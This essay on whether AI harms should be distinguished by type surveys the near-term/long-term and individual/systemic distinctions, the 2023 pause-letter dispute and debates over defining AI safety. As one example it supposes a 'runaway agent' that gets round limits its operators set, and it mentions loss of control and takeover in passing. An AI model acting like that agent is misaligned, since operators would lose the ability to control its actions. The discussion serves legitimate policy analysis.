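# Whether AI Harms Should Be Distinguished by Type

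## The distinctions people draw between AI harms

Researchers, campaigners and officials who try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort it into types, most often by time. "Near-term" harms are those that AI causes now or will probably cause soon, mostly through existing systems. "Long-term" harms are those that people expect later, usually from more capable systems or with lasting effects. Another distinction is between harms to individuals and "systemic" harms to a society, a market or an institution. Many people also set apart catastrophic harms, such as mass death or the collapse of vital institutions, and existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The types matter in practice because funders, conferences and legislatures treat them differently.

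People disagree about whether to distinguish AI harms by type. Some think that anyone choosing between efforts to prevent AI harm should rank them by how much harm each will probably prevent, and that the type of harm should not otherwise affect the ranking. This may be called the merits-only view. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini take a related position about the research field. They count all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, and they refuse to separate catastrophic harms sharply from others. Opponents of the merits-only view answer that some types reflect things that should affect a decision, such as how good the evidence is, whether anyone can undo the damage, what justice requires, or who can be held accountable.

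"Harm" here means a setback to someone's interests, or to a group or institution on which people depend. A risk is a possible harm, which one describes by its probability and its severity. Both words are very general, so it helps to have some particular harms in view:

- *The hiring tool.* A company buys software that ranks job applicants. The software learned from the company's past decisions, and it ranks women below equally qualified men.
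- *The weapon.* Someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen, and who lacks the skill to make one, gets the missing steps from an AI system.
- *The concentration of power.* Over a couple of decades, the firms that own the most capable AI systems take a growing share of income and of the influence that comes with it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, lists this as "power centralization" and includes under it the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.
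- *The runaway agent.* An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, for instance on websites or in a company's files, and does not only answer questions. This one gets round a limit that its operators set, and carries on with something they would have stopped.

The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", are hard to apply to any of the four cases, including the two that seem easy. Someone who knows the labels would probably call the hiring tool "near-term" and the runaway agent "long-term", and might hesitate over the other two.

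### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Two researchers then at Oxford and Cambridge, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected the ways in which writers on AI had used the two words. They found four different questions running together, and gave each a name:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from the AI systems of today, or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects on society come at once, or much further into the future?
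- Certainty: do people understand the problem fairly well, or is it still speculative?
- Extremity: does one attend to harms of every size, or give priority to those that may be particularly large?

A single writer can mix these distinctions. In a career guide to AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is "much more advanced than it is today". Because the two definitions use different criteria, an issue can fit both, as the concentration of power does, since people already struggle with it and better AI would make it worse. An issue can also fit neither, such as a slow effect of today's software that nobody notices until 2050.

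The question "when?" can refer to capabilities or to impacts. Certainty and extremity have less to do with time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as reasons a researcher might have for choosing a problem. These reasons conflict because the problems with the highest stakes tend to be ones that nobody has yet observed. A researcher who wants certainty and one who wants to work where the stakes are highest will therefore tend to choose different problems, even if they agree about every fact.

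All four distinctions are matters of degree. If each were simplified to two options, there would be sixteen combinations, and "near-term" and "long-term" in their usual senses would cover only three, leaving thirteen without a name. "Near-term" would cover two, because it refers to existing systems with immediate, well-understood effects of any size. "Long-term" would cover one, advanced systems with distant, speculative and enormous effects.

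The pair of labels would still be a harmless shorthand if few harms fell into the fourteen combinations they leave out, which would be the case if all four dimensions were closely correlated. Prunkl and Whittlestone grant that the dimensions are not independent, and the four example harms give a rough check of how closely they are correlated.

| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
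|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Existing systems | At once for the applicant; possibly decades for the group | Fairly high | Modest for each person, large across a labour market |
| AI help with a biological weapon | Existing systems or somewhat better ones | An attack could come soon; some effects could last for generations | Low: a rare event, and the size of AI's contribution is in dispute | Up to mass death |
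| Slow concentration of economic power | Existing systems, and more so with advanced ones | Begins now and builds over decades | Middling: a visible start, an unknown end | Large, and spread over whole societies |
| Agent outside its operators' control | Anything from existing agents to far more advanced ones | From today to the distant future | High for small failures, low for a takeover | From trivial to existential |

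Any entry in the table can be disputed. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that placing an issue on such a grid already takes a stand on unsettled questions, and they welcome the resulting debate. Still, it is hard to find a reasonable set of entries that would make even one of these harms entirely near-term or entirely long-term. The hiring tool comes closest to being near-term in every column. The weapon combines existing or almost existing systems with the highest stakes and poor evidence, a combination that neither label describes. The runaway agent has no single place in the table, because "loss of control" covers both a program that sends some emails it shouldn't have and a system that nobody can switch off. Calling the whole category "long-term" applies that label to both.

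The "impacts" column lists effects that last for decades, even for a hiring tool, because the tool's rejections can affect later hiring decisions. An applicant whom the software rejects misses out on experience that the next employer's software will look for, and the company's next tool learns from records that don't include her. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices of this sort might have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences", and raised the same question about changing norms of privacy. A University of Cambridge essay, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, describes how algorithmic bias, job losses and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality than exists today.

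Both works argue that something could happen, but neither measures how long the effects of an existing system last. "Long-lasting" also means different things to different people. To a labour economist, a pattern of exclusion that persists for fifty years is a long-term effect. Someone concerned with humanity's survival over thousands of years may accept everything in the previous paragraph and still regard the exclusion as a short-term problem, unless it could last for centuries, and nobody has yet described a convincing way that would happen. The case of the hiring tool therefore shows that existing systems can have effects well beyond the present, but it does not show effects on the scale that most interests people who worry about extinction.

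Military hardware is a plainer example of persistence. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, notes in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) that some American nuclear weapons systems still ran on eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s, according to a 2016 report. The B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s, and the US plans to fly it through the 2050s. If the air force installed today's AI software in the bomber and didn't update it for decades, as happened with the floppy disks, a "near-term" system would be making targeting decisions thirty years from now.

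The opposite mismatch, advanced AI that does harm soon, is easier to accept now than when Baum wrote. He defined long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and pointed out that nothing in this definition puts it far away. Surveys of AI researchers gave dates spread over many decades, some of them quite close. He also said that the words were relative to when he was writing, in 2019 and 2020, and would shift with time. They have since shifted. An agent that works for hours on a programming task without supervision was speculative then and is an ordinary product in 2026. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to both words on these grounds. It argues that "near-term" is wrong for bias and discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and that "long-term" is wrong for failures to control AI, which may cause significant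 harm within a decade, "if not already". The words also make people who work on "near-term" problems sound a little short-sighted and people who work on "long-term" ones sound a little wiser.

Baum lists six things the words can mean. Five of them (chronology, feasibility, certainty, capability and impact) overlap heavily with the four dimensions above. The sixth, urgency, adds something new, because people may have to act against a harm long before it arrives. The Cambridge essay describes this problem, usually called the Collingridge dilemma: early in a technology's life people cannot predict its effects, and by the time the effects are visible it is often too late to change them. The slow concentration of power is an example. Its worst consequences may be twenty years away, but a government that waits for them will face firms that have had twenty years to grow strong.

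The individual/systemic pair raises fewer problems of definition. An individual harm falls on identifiable people and can be described one person at a time, as when an applicant is denied a job. A systemic harm affects a society, market or institution and can't be found by examining one person or one use. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) holds that it sometimes exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that it can arise even when every AI system involved works as its designers intended. This second pair cuts across the first, since the hiring tool causes individual harm when one employer uses it and systemic harm when most employers in an industry use it and all reject the same people.

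### How the labels became names for two groups

The words are loose, but they have lasted partly because they came to stand for people as well as problems.

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) is the fullest early account of this divide. Baum calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Futurists want attention to go to radically transformative AI in the long term, while presentists want it to go to AI that exists or soon will. Baum traces the futurists to the early days of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted machines that could improve themselves and would leave human intelligence far behind. The presentists emerged when such predictions failed, and most researchers turned to narrow systems that worked and came to regard talk of human-level AI as an embarrassment. The argument revived in the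 2010s, when deep learning began to produce impressive results and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded some prominent people that advanced AI might destroy humanity.

The researcher Kate Crawford wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that worries about superhuman AI were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and gave the example of software that discriminates by race and sex. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research in industry, compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI within 25 years.

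Etzioni's argument shows how loose labels can confuse a debate. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never claimed superhuman AI was close, only that it would be dangerous and that preparing for it might take a long time. Prunkl and Whittlestone use the exchange to show two people disputing when superhuman AI would arrive, when they really disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything.

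Ng and Crawford are also an odd pair, since they belonged to one faction only in the sense that neither wanted to talk about superintelligence. Baum's presentists were mostly working computer scientists, who disliked speculation because it was untestable and might make their colleagues respect them less. Many of them had no particular interest in AI's social effects, whereas Crawford criticized what they were building.

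Baum called the division a generalisation and acknowledged that some experts supported both claims. He thought it would be more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who care what it does to society, which would put Crawford and Bostrom in the same group. He also found their quarrel ironic, because the futurists' concern for people not yet born and opposition to racial bias both rest on the principle that all lives count equally. A year later, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and said it was a mistake to think their concerns were disconnected.

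The quarrel reached a much wider public in March 2023 with the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. Its best-known passage is a series of questions about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might outnumber and replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The first work in its references was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", whose lead author was the linguist Emily Bender. The second was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

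*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) agrees with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labels that tell real media from synthetic, and with its remark that such decisions should not be left to unelected technology executives. But it argues that fearmongering about imaginary "powerful digital minds" drowned these out. It links the letter to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and calls this a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. It says the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the statement's four signatories, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring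 active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Was the complaint fair? The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, and it asked for legal liability for harm that AI causes. But it put nearly all of this in the future, as something humanity might choose to allow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made that the centre of their reply in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted the letter's three broad subjects (misinformation, labour and safety) and argued that in each it had chosen the wrong version:

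- On misinformation, the letter feared floods of deliberate propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to people who trust wrong answers, and to the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and then found errors in 41 of them.
- On labour, the letter imagined the end of all jobs, while workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT were earning less than two dollars an hour.
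- On safety, the letter feared for civilisation, while existing chatbots were already leaking confidential details.

The two sides listed much the same subjects. They disagreed about whether the harms were present or future, how powerful the systems were, and whether to blame the technology or the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that worry about existential risk had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from present problems, but they gave no data showing that attention or money had shifted.

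Gebru and colleagues list the concentration of power among the ongoing harms, while other writers list it among the distant ones. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of AI policy in Africa, put it under "structural" safety, their name for longer-term risks that may grow as AI becomes more capable. Both classifications are reasonable, because companies are gathering power now but the result that people fear most is some way off. A funder who supports only near-term work and one who supports only long-term work could therefore both have good reason to pay for the same project.

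The cognitive scientist Marcus signed the letter, though he was not a futurist. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he held that large language models had little to do with superintelligence. His immediate worry was what he called mediocre AI, by which he meant unreliable software with a very large number of users and growing access to the world. He thought that criminals and terrorists might use it to cause mass death, and also that future systems might be much harder to control than present ones. He wrote that this was "not an either/or situation", and pointed out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, yet nobody concludes that doctors should stop working on sepsis. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants all the effort to go to one side, but it is less help to someone deciding how to divide a fixed budget.

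### How far the picture of two camps is true

Bristow and colleagues wrote their essay after the letter. They describe two stereotypes, Ethics and Alignment, mostly to challenge them. According to the stereotypes, people in the Ethics camp care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, see the problem as social, and think the excitement about AI is unjustified. People in the Alignment camp care about extinction, see the problem as technical, and take their philosophy from longtermism and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the means available.

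They accept some of this. They suggest that one of the root differences is a factual disagreement about how likely autonomous AI is to escape human control. People in Alignment generally think that uncontrollable systems will eventually be possible if the technology keeps developing, while people in Ethics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects how urgent each group thinks the matter is, what kinds of regulation it considers proportionate, and even whether it believes the other side is arguing in good faith. The groups also differ in their values. Alignment's research agenda mostly reflects a concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics gives priority to those who are worst off. Ethics developed from work on fairness and the social study of technology, and Alignment from problems in control theory, so many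 of their members have hardly talked to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still find the divide in the research literature.

Dividing the debate into two groups becomes a caricature when people assume that everyone belongs to one of them and that each group believes everything on its list. Bristow and colleagues name at least ten other parties to the debate, including security professionals, open-source developers, investors and people in the majority world, the poorer countries where most of humanity lives. On many questions, opinion does not follow the divide neatly, such as whether intelligence can be measured with a number, or how dangerous it is to publish a model for anyone to download. The two groups also agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility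 seriously, both want stronger regulation, and both fear that flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later.

Their essay maps published arguments rather than surveying people, so it does not show how many people hold the stereotyped views in full. This is a real gap for sceptics of the two-camp picture. A handful of people like Marcus would be enough to prove that the camps do not include everyone, but most researchers could still belong to one or the other.

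Even if the camps are real, that would not settle whether the harms come in two types. On this account, the groups differ in their estimates of probability, their views about whose interests come first, and their academic training. Prunkl and Whittlestone give a similar account of the beliefs behind people's priorities. Someone who thinks the worst off should come first will probably work on social justice, whatever they believe about the timing of advanced AI. People who expect very fast progress will think preparation is urgent, regardless of their views on obligations to future people. Neither priority depends much on when the harm would occur.

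### When a distinction is principled

Even so, distinctions between harms need not be arbitrary. People have to divide up work somehow, and a distinction that is useless for one job can be right for another. Baum similarly remarks that "near-term" may properly mean one thing to a programmer and another to a policymaker.

A distinction between harms is principled for a particular decision if it is based on a feature that itself matters to that decision, not just a rough proxy for one that does. One can test this by naming the decision and the feature that is supposed to matter, then looking for two harms that share the feature but have different labels. If the decision should treat them alike, the label adds nothing beyond the feature.

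Suppose that an attack with an AI-designed pathogen would kill a thousand people next year, and a runaway AI agent would kill a thousand people in 2050. Someone may give the later deaths less moral weight because they are less likely to happen, but then the difference is due to probability rather than the date. Giving them less weight *only* because they come later is what philosophers call pure time preference, and it needs a separate argument.

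Funding decisions are more complicated. A foundation may reasonably prefer projects whose results it can observe, since it can then stop paying for the ones that fail. Whether a project addresses near-term harm is a poor guide to whether the foundation will be able to observe its results. An audit of the hiring tool will show within a year or so whether the rankings have become fairer, whereas nobody can observe a takeover that did not happen. But a test of whether today's agents respect their operators' limits also gives results within a year, and people usually file it under long-term risk.

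A distinction between harms needs less justification when it is used to organise research. The people who audit hiring software need statistics and employment law, and the people who assess biological threats need microbiology. Putting them in separate departments reflects this difference in skills and implies nothing about which problem is worse.

The distinction between individual and systemic harms is easiest to defend in law. A court that awards damages needs a claimant, a defendant and a causal link between them. A rejected job applicant can point to an employer and a decision, but no one can point to a single act that concentrated economic power. The distinction therefore marks an essential difference for the purpose of awarding damages, although it would be a serious mistake to infer that the concentration of power is the smaller harm because no one can sue over it.

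A defender of the familiar labels might say that this asks too much, and that rough stand-ins are often good enough. Most countries use age to decide who may drive, and few people want to replace the rule with an individual test of maturity. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the label matters in itself, and its strength depends on how often the label fails to match the feature it stands in for.

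Iluobe and Selvan cite Prunkl and Whittlestone's criticism but still divide AI safety in two, to show which institutions can respond. They think a national government can at least partly manage "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, with the tools it has, while "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power and the loss of human oversight, require international coordination. They insist that neither category is more important than the other. Their division is much better than a bare appeal to near and long term, because they state the decision it is meant to inform and the feature that separates the two categories. But the labels fit that feature only loosely. They call cybercrime "proximate", although cybercriminals routinely work across borders and a national government is poorly placed to stop them alone. They call dependence on foreign technology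 "structural", although they observe that it is building up now. For an African government deciding what it can do by itself and what it must negotiate with others, the useful question about each harm is whether domestic law can reach the people who cause it.

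## The case for judging every effort on its merits alone

Iluobe and Selvan sorted harms to help African governments see which ones they could handle alone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as a research field in *What Is AI Safety?*, which also appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. Under their inclusive definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on the biased hiring tool therefore counts as fully as work on the runaway agent.

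Many researchers would probably agree readily with the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this agreement often fails to guide what people do, and they explain why using a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept is the one they actually use to sort cases. A researcher may sincerely define AI safety as preventing harm from AI and still be surprised to find a talk on hiring software at an AI safety conference. The mismatch matters because the boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with, and whom politicians treat as experts.

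Two narrower conceptions compete with theirs. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. They find this view in researchers' definitions, such as one from 2021 that puts the "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify a system's hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. A method for detecting unusual inputs would count as AI safety under this conception, but a proposal to license companies that train very large models would not, nor would a philosophical argument that intelligent agents tend to seek power.

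Some writers restrict the field in the opposite direction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Ralph Nader's criticism of the car industry to AI, says AI safety should focus on "the real harms playing out now", which fall hardest on already marginalised people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss this position, but their argument counts against it just as much, because the position would rule out work on runaway agents however much harm that work might prevent.

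### From two purposes to one definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, which means asking which concept it would be best to have and treating the word's current meaning as only a starting point. A concept can only be best for some purpose, so they name two. A concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI does. They think a definition affects harm indirectly, by influencing which projects get funded and which experts people listen to.

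On the first purpose, they point out that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to make models withstand deliberately misleading inputs, tune them with people's ratings of their answers, and work out what happens inside them. None of this work is deeply connected to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. How far other harms share causes is an empirical question, but this example is enough to make a strict boundary look odd. They argue that a definition broader than theirs would fail too, because it would include projects that don't aim to prevent harm and so have nothing that unites them with the rest.

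*AI Safety for Everyone*, a review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), gives this case some support. They started with 2,783 papers and kept 383 that were clearly motivated by a need for safe AI. The most common risk in these papers was "noise and outliers", meaning errors that arise when data are corrupted or unusual. Only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, according to *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Tech Policy Press' summary of the review for general readers.

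But the search partly explains the result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for titles, abstracts and keywords containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" was bound to bring in papers about noisy data. They also left out the online forums that host much of the discussion of existential risk, and their search ended in November 2023. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 conference papers and defined safety research as work on highly capable systems, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Unsurprisingly, they found a field much closer to the Catastrophic Conception. They acknowledge that their definitions were their main design decision.

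This is a difficulty for the first purpose. Deciding which research programmes are central to AI safety already requires some idea of what AI safety is, and a believer in the Catastrophic Conception would list different ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument works well against people who accept present-day work on robustness as a central case, as most technical researchers do. It is weaker against someone who thinks that such work became part of the field only because it might help with more dangerous systems later.

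### Three imagined communities

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways in which the research community might set its priorities:

- In the *Safe Scenario*, people rank projects by how much harm from AI each can be expected to prevent. Politicians consult experts to the extent that they know how to prevent such harm.
- In the *Catastrophic Scenario*, people do the same, but count only catastrophic harms from future systems.
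- In the *Engineering Scenario*, every harm counts, but only projects with recognisable engineering methods qualify, and only engineers give advice.

Both restricted communities would automatically give some useful projects lower priority and would exclude some knowledgeable people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safe Scenario would probably prevent more harm than either community or any other way of setting priorities.

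They add several reasons specific to the Catastrophic Scenario. Researchers who know more about how technology and society interact may have ideas that also help with catastrophic risks. Technical work on existing systems is also much easier to do and assess. If the field formally covers only future systems, work on present ones qualifies only when its authors claim that the lessons will carry over. Two teams could then run much the same experiments, but only the team that already believed in the Catastrophic Conception would think to make that claim, so the definition would act as gatekeeping. Finally, companies could talk a great deal about future catastrophe while resisting effective regulation of what they sell today, a practice critics call safety-washing.

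On this view, researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms should publish in the same venues, and should set up new ones if existing conferences can't accommodate both. People who study toxic output should follow research on the inner workings of models, and people who study deception by AI should draw on what social scientists know about misinformation. AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Funders of AI safety should be open to projects whose authors never mention catastrophe.

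### A rule that does not pick the winner

In the Safe Scenario, work on catastrophic risks loses only its *automatic* priority. It will still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, so the argument is not a case for moving money to present harms, though readers could easily take it as one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do suspect that work on catastrophic risks would not rank first in a fair comparison, but they say so in a parenthesis, offer no calculation, and don't rest their argument on it.

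*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes a popular argument that we should concentrate on existential risks alone because the stakes are higher than for anything else. Silva and Oduro quote two well-known examples from 2023. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called the prospect of machines replacing us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

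Both remarks compare harms by how bad they would be, but the merits-only view calls for comparing efforts. That requires knowing how bad the harm each effort addresses would be, how likely it is, and how much the work would change that likelihood or the damage. A million dollars might do a lot to fix a hiring tool and almost nothing to stop a takeover, or the reverse. Even if extinction is the worst possible outcome, a particular project to prevent it could be a waste of money.

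*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* also bases its reply on the stakes. It draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive existential risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and accumulative ones, in which damage to economies and institutions builds up until society collapses. Lost jobs and unequal access to AI might look like short-term problems and still lead to catastrophe. This is a reason to study labour markets, but it would convince even someone who cared only about catastrophe, so it does little to support the claim that smaller harms deserve attention in their own right.

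Since the rule leaves the ranking open, the Safe Scenario might look almost the same as the Catastrophic one. If an honest comparison ranked biological weapons and loss of control at the top and hiring tools far down, funders who followed the merits-only view would send nearly all their money to catastrophic risks. Shared conferences and merged teams might still be useful, but they would need a separate justification.

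### Whether the rule wins by definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini evaluate each community by how much harm it prevents. They describe the Safe Scenario as the community that selects projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, so it would be strange if that community did worse. The general claim is close to arithmetic, because the best project on a full list is at least as good as the best project on a shortened version of it. But the same project may be the best on both lists, so the arithmetic doesn't show that restricting the list leads to a worse choice.

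Judging every effort on its merits also assumes that people can tell which project is best. Suppose a foundation can pay for only one project. It knows that an audit of hiring tools would prevent 10 units of harm. Ten projects on runaway agents would each prevent 5 units, but the foundation's estimates for them are so rough that they range from 0 to 20. If it ranks all the projects by its estimates, it will choose the agent project it rated at 20 and prevent 5 units of harm. A foundation whose charter allowed only audits would have prevented 10. With different numbers, a charter limited to catastrophic risks would do better instead. A restriction that looks arbitrary can therefore protect people from their own bad estimates.

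A defender of the rule can answer that the foundation miscalculated. If it knows that its estimates for agent projects are unreliable, it should lower the surprisingly high ones before making any comparisons, and then it would choose the audit. This seems right, and it means the rule can still describe what to aim at. But philosophers have long distinguished a standard for judging decisions from a procedure for making them, and a good standard can be a poor procedure. For example, drivers should avoid accidents, but a city that replaced its speed limits with an instruction to do so would probably have more accidents.

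The more specific points about gatekeeping, safety-washing and the usefulness of wider expertise are claims about how researchers and companies behave. They don't follow from any definition, and they could be false. Most of the case for the Safety Conception depends on them, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini present them as plausible and give little evidence for them.

### Specialists and fixed mandates

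Institutions usually deal with different kinds of harm separately. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), a column for the news site Semafor, uses the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects people from physical harm at work. Albergotti asks readers to imagine OSHA also having to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no organisation or profession has the "bandwidth" for every effect of AI, and that the people who guard against bioweapons probably shouldn't decide how diverse a chatbot's pictures are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for well over a decade, told him that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

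The merits-only view is compatible with much of this. The United States does have an agency for discrimination at work, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and Congress decides how much money each of the two gets. Specialists can do the work while somebody above them compares the results. On this reading, the rule applies to the foundation or legislature that divides a budget, and a microbiologist doesn't need a view on hiring software. It is less clear that anyone above the specialists makes the comparison. Legislatures seldom rank agencies by harm prevented per dollar, and much of the money for AI safety comes from donors who chose their subject before they saw any proposals.

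Yudkowsky can also reply that if every restriction on a community's choice of projects makes it less effective against harm, restricting it to AI must do so too. Some researchers might prevent more harm by working on malaria. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can say that they are discussing only harms from AI, and that a field needs some boundary to stay coherent. But this implies that people with related knowledge do well to concentrate on one kind of harm, and a researcher who works only on extinction can make the same argument.

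A research agenda can be narrow without claiming priority over other work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sets out research directions on existential risk alone. Its preface acknowledges that it neglects many other social and safety issues, and says it isn't trying to establish existential safety as "an overriding ethical priority". It also describes the overlap with present-day safety and ethics as an opportunity to collaborate. This is consistent with judging every effort on its merits alone, but a funder would depart from that view by treating the agenda as a list of the only AI harms that matter.

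The proposal to abolish separate ethics and safety teams is harder to defend, because it concerns how a company organises its staff, and the ranking of harms doesn't settle that. Specialised teams build up skill, and a small team with its own budget can protect work on an unpopular subject. But separate teams can also miss a problem that falls between them, or fix the same one twice. Albergotti mentions that Google had recently moved 90 per cent of an AI ethics group into its much larger Trust and Safety team, the sort of merger Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. The move might give the ethics staff more influence over products, but the company might just as easily lose interest in their subject. Nobody seems to have compared how much harm merged and separate teams prevent, so the advice remains a reasonable guess.

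### Concept creep

Other critics worry about the effect of using the word "safety" so broadly. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe the change using an idea from psychology. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam observed that harm-related concepts tend to expand in two directions. One of his examples is bullying, a word researchers in the 1970s used for repeated, intentional aggression by children towards someone less powerful. Researchers later applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single or unintentional act, which Haslam calls vertical creep. They also applied it to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or harassing someone online, which he calls horizontal creep.

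Fearnley and Habli describe how the concept of "safety" has expanded from a common engineering definition, under which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers mostly had in mind direct physical harms, like burns and broken bones, along with severe psychological injury. AI researchers and governments have since expanded the concept horizontally to cover existential risk and systemic injustice, such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy. They have also expanded it vertically to cover effects on mood and emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology, since a chatbot, unlike a nuclear plant, can act as a friend to a lonely teenager.

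*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) proposes another new class of safety concerns about how AI engages with people's emotions, including harms to their relationships and their sense of who they are.

This history complicates the dispute over who changed the meaning of "AI safety". Yudkowsky guesses that people who work on bias are broadening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that AI safety had always included a wide range of issues and that the British government had tried to narrow it. By Fearnley and Habli's measure, discrimination and extinction are both recent additions. Their measure starts with engineering, though, not with the phrase "AI safety". Albergotti reports that for most of the decade before 2024, the people who used that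 phrase were a small group worried about catastrophe.

Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the creep is good or bad overall. Among its benefits, they expect people who manage risk to look at more of what a system does and to notice how different harms affect each other. They also expect better safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If "safe" could mean many things, a developer has to spell out which harms the argument covers and whom it protects.

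They also describe some drawbacks. Researchers disagree about what belongs in the field, and some worry that it has taken on too much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Tests can also become less useful if people count every good property of a model as safety, because a company can then present a general improvement in ability as progress on safety. Critics call this safety-washing as well, so each side of the debate can say that the other's definition encourages it.

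Under the older engineering definition, a system is unsafe only if its risk is unacceptable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception has no such threshold, so a project to prevent a trivial harm belongs to the field as fully as a project to prevent a massacre, and the ranking has to separate them afterwards. A broad definition does no damage if the ranking works, because being in the field only means that a project gets compared with the others. But if the ranking fails and people fund whatever carries the label, the dilution that worries Tasioulas is real.

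Any definition will have hard cases. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, mentions the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Under the Safety Conception it would be, since exhaust fumes harm people. That use of the word is defensible, but most people who ask a dealer whether a car is safe aren't asking about its exhaust.

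A looser arrangement may already exist. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", meaning that different communities can work on it together without agreeing on its exact definition. He compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either and fail the other. People can cooperate this way for a long time, but they can't rank projects until someone decides what to rank them by.

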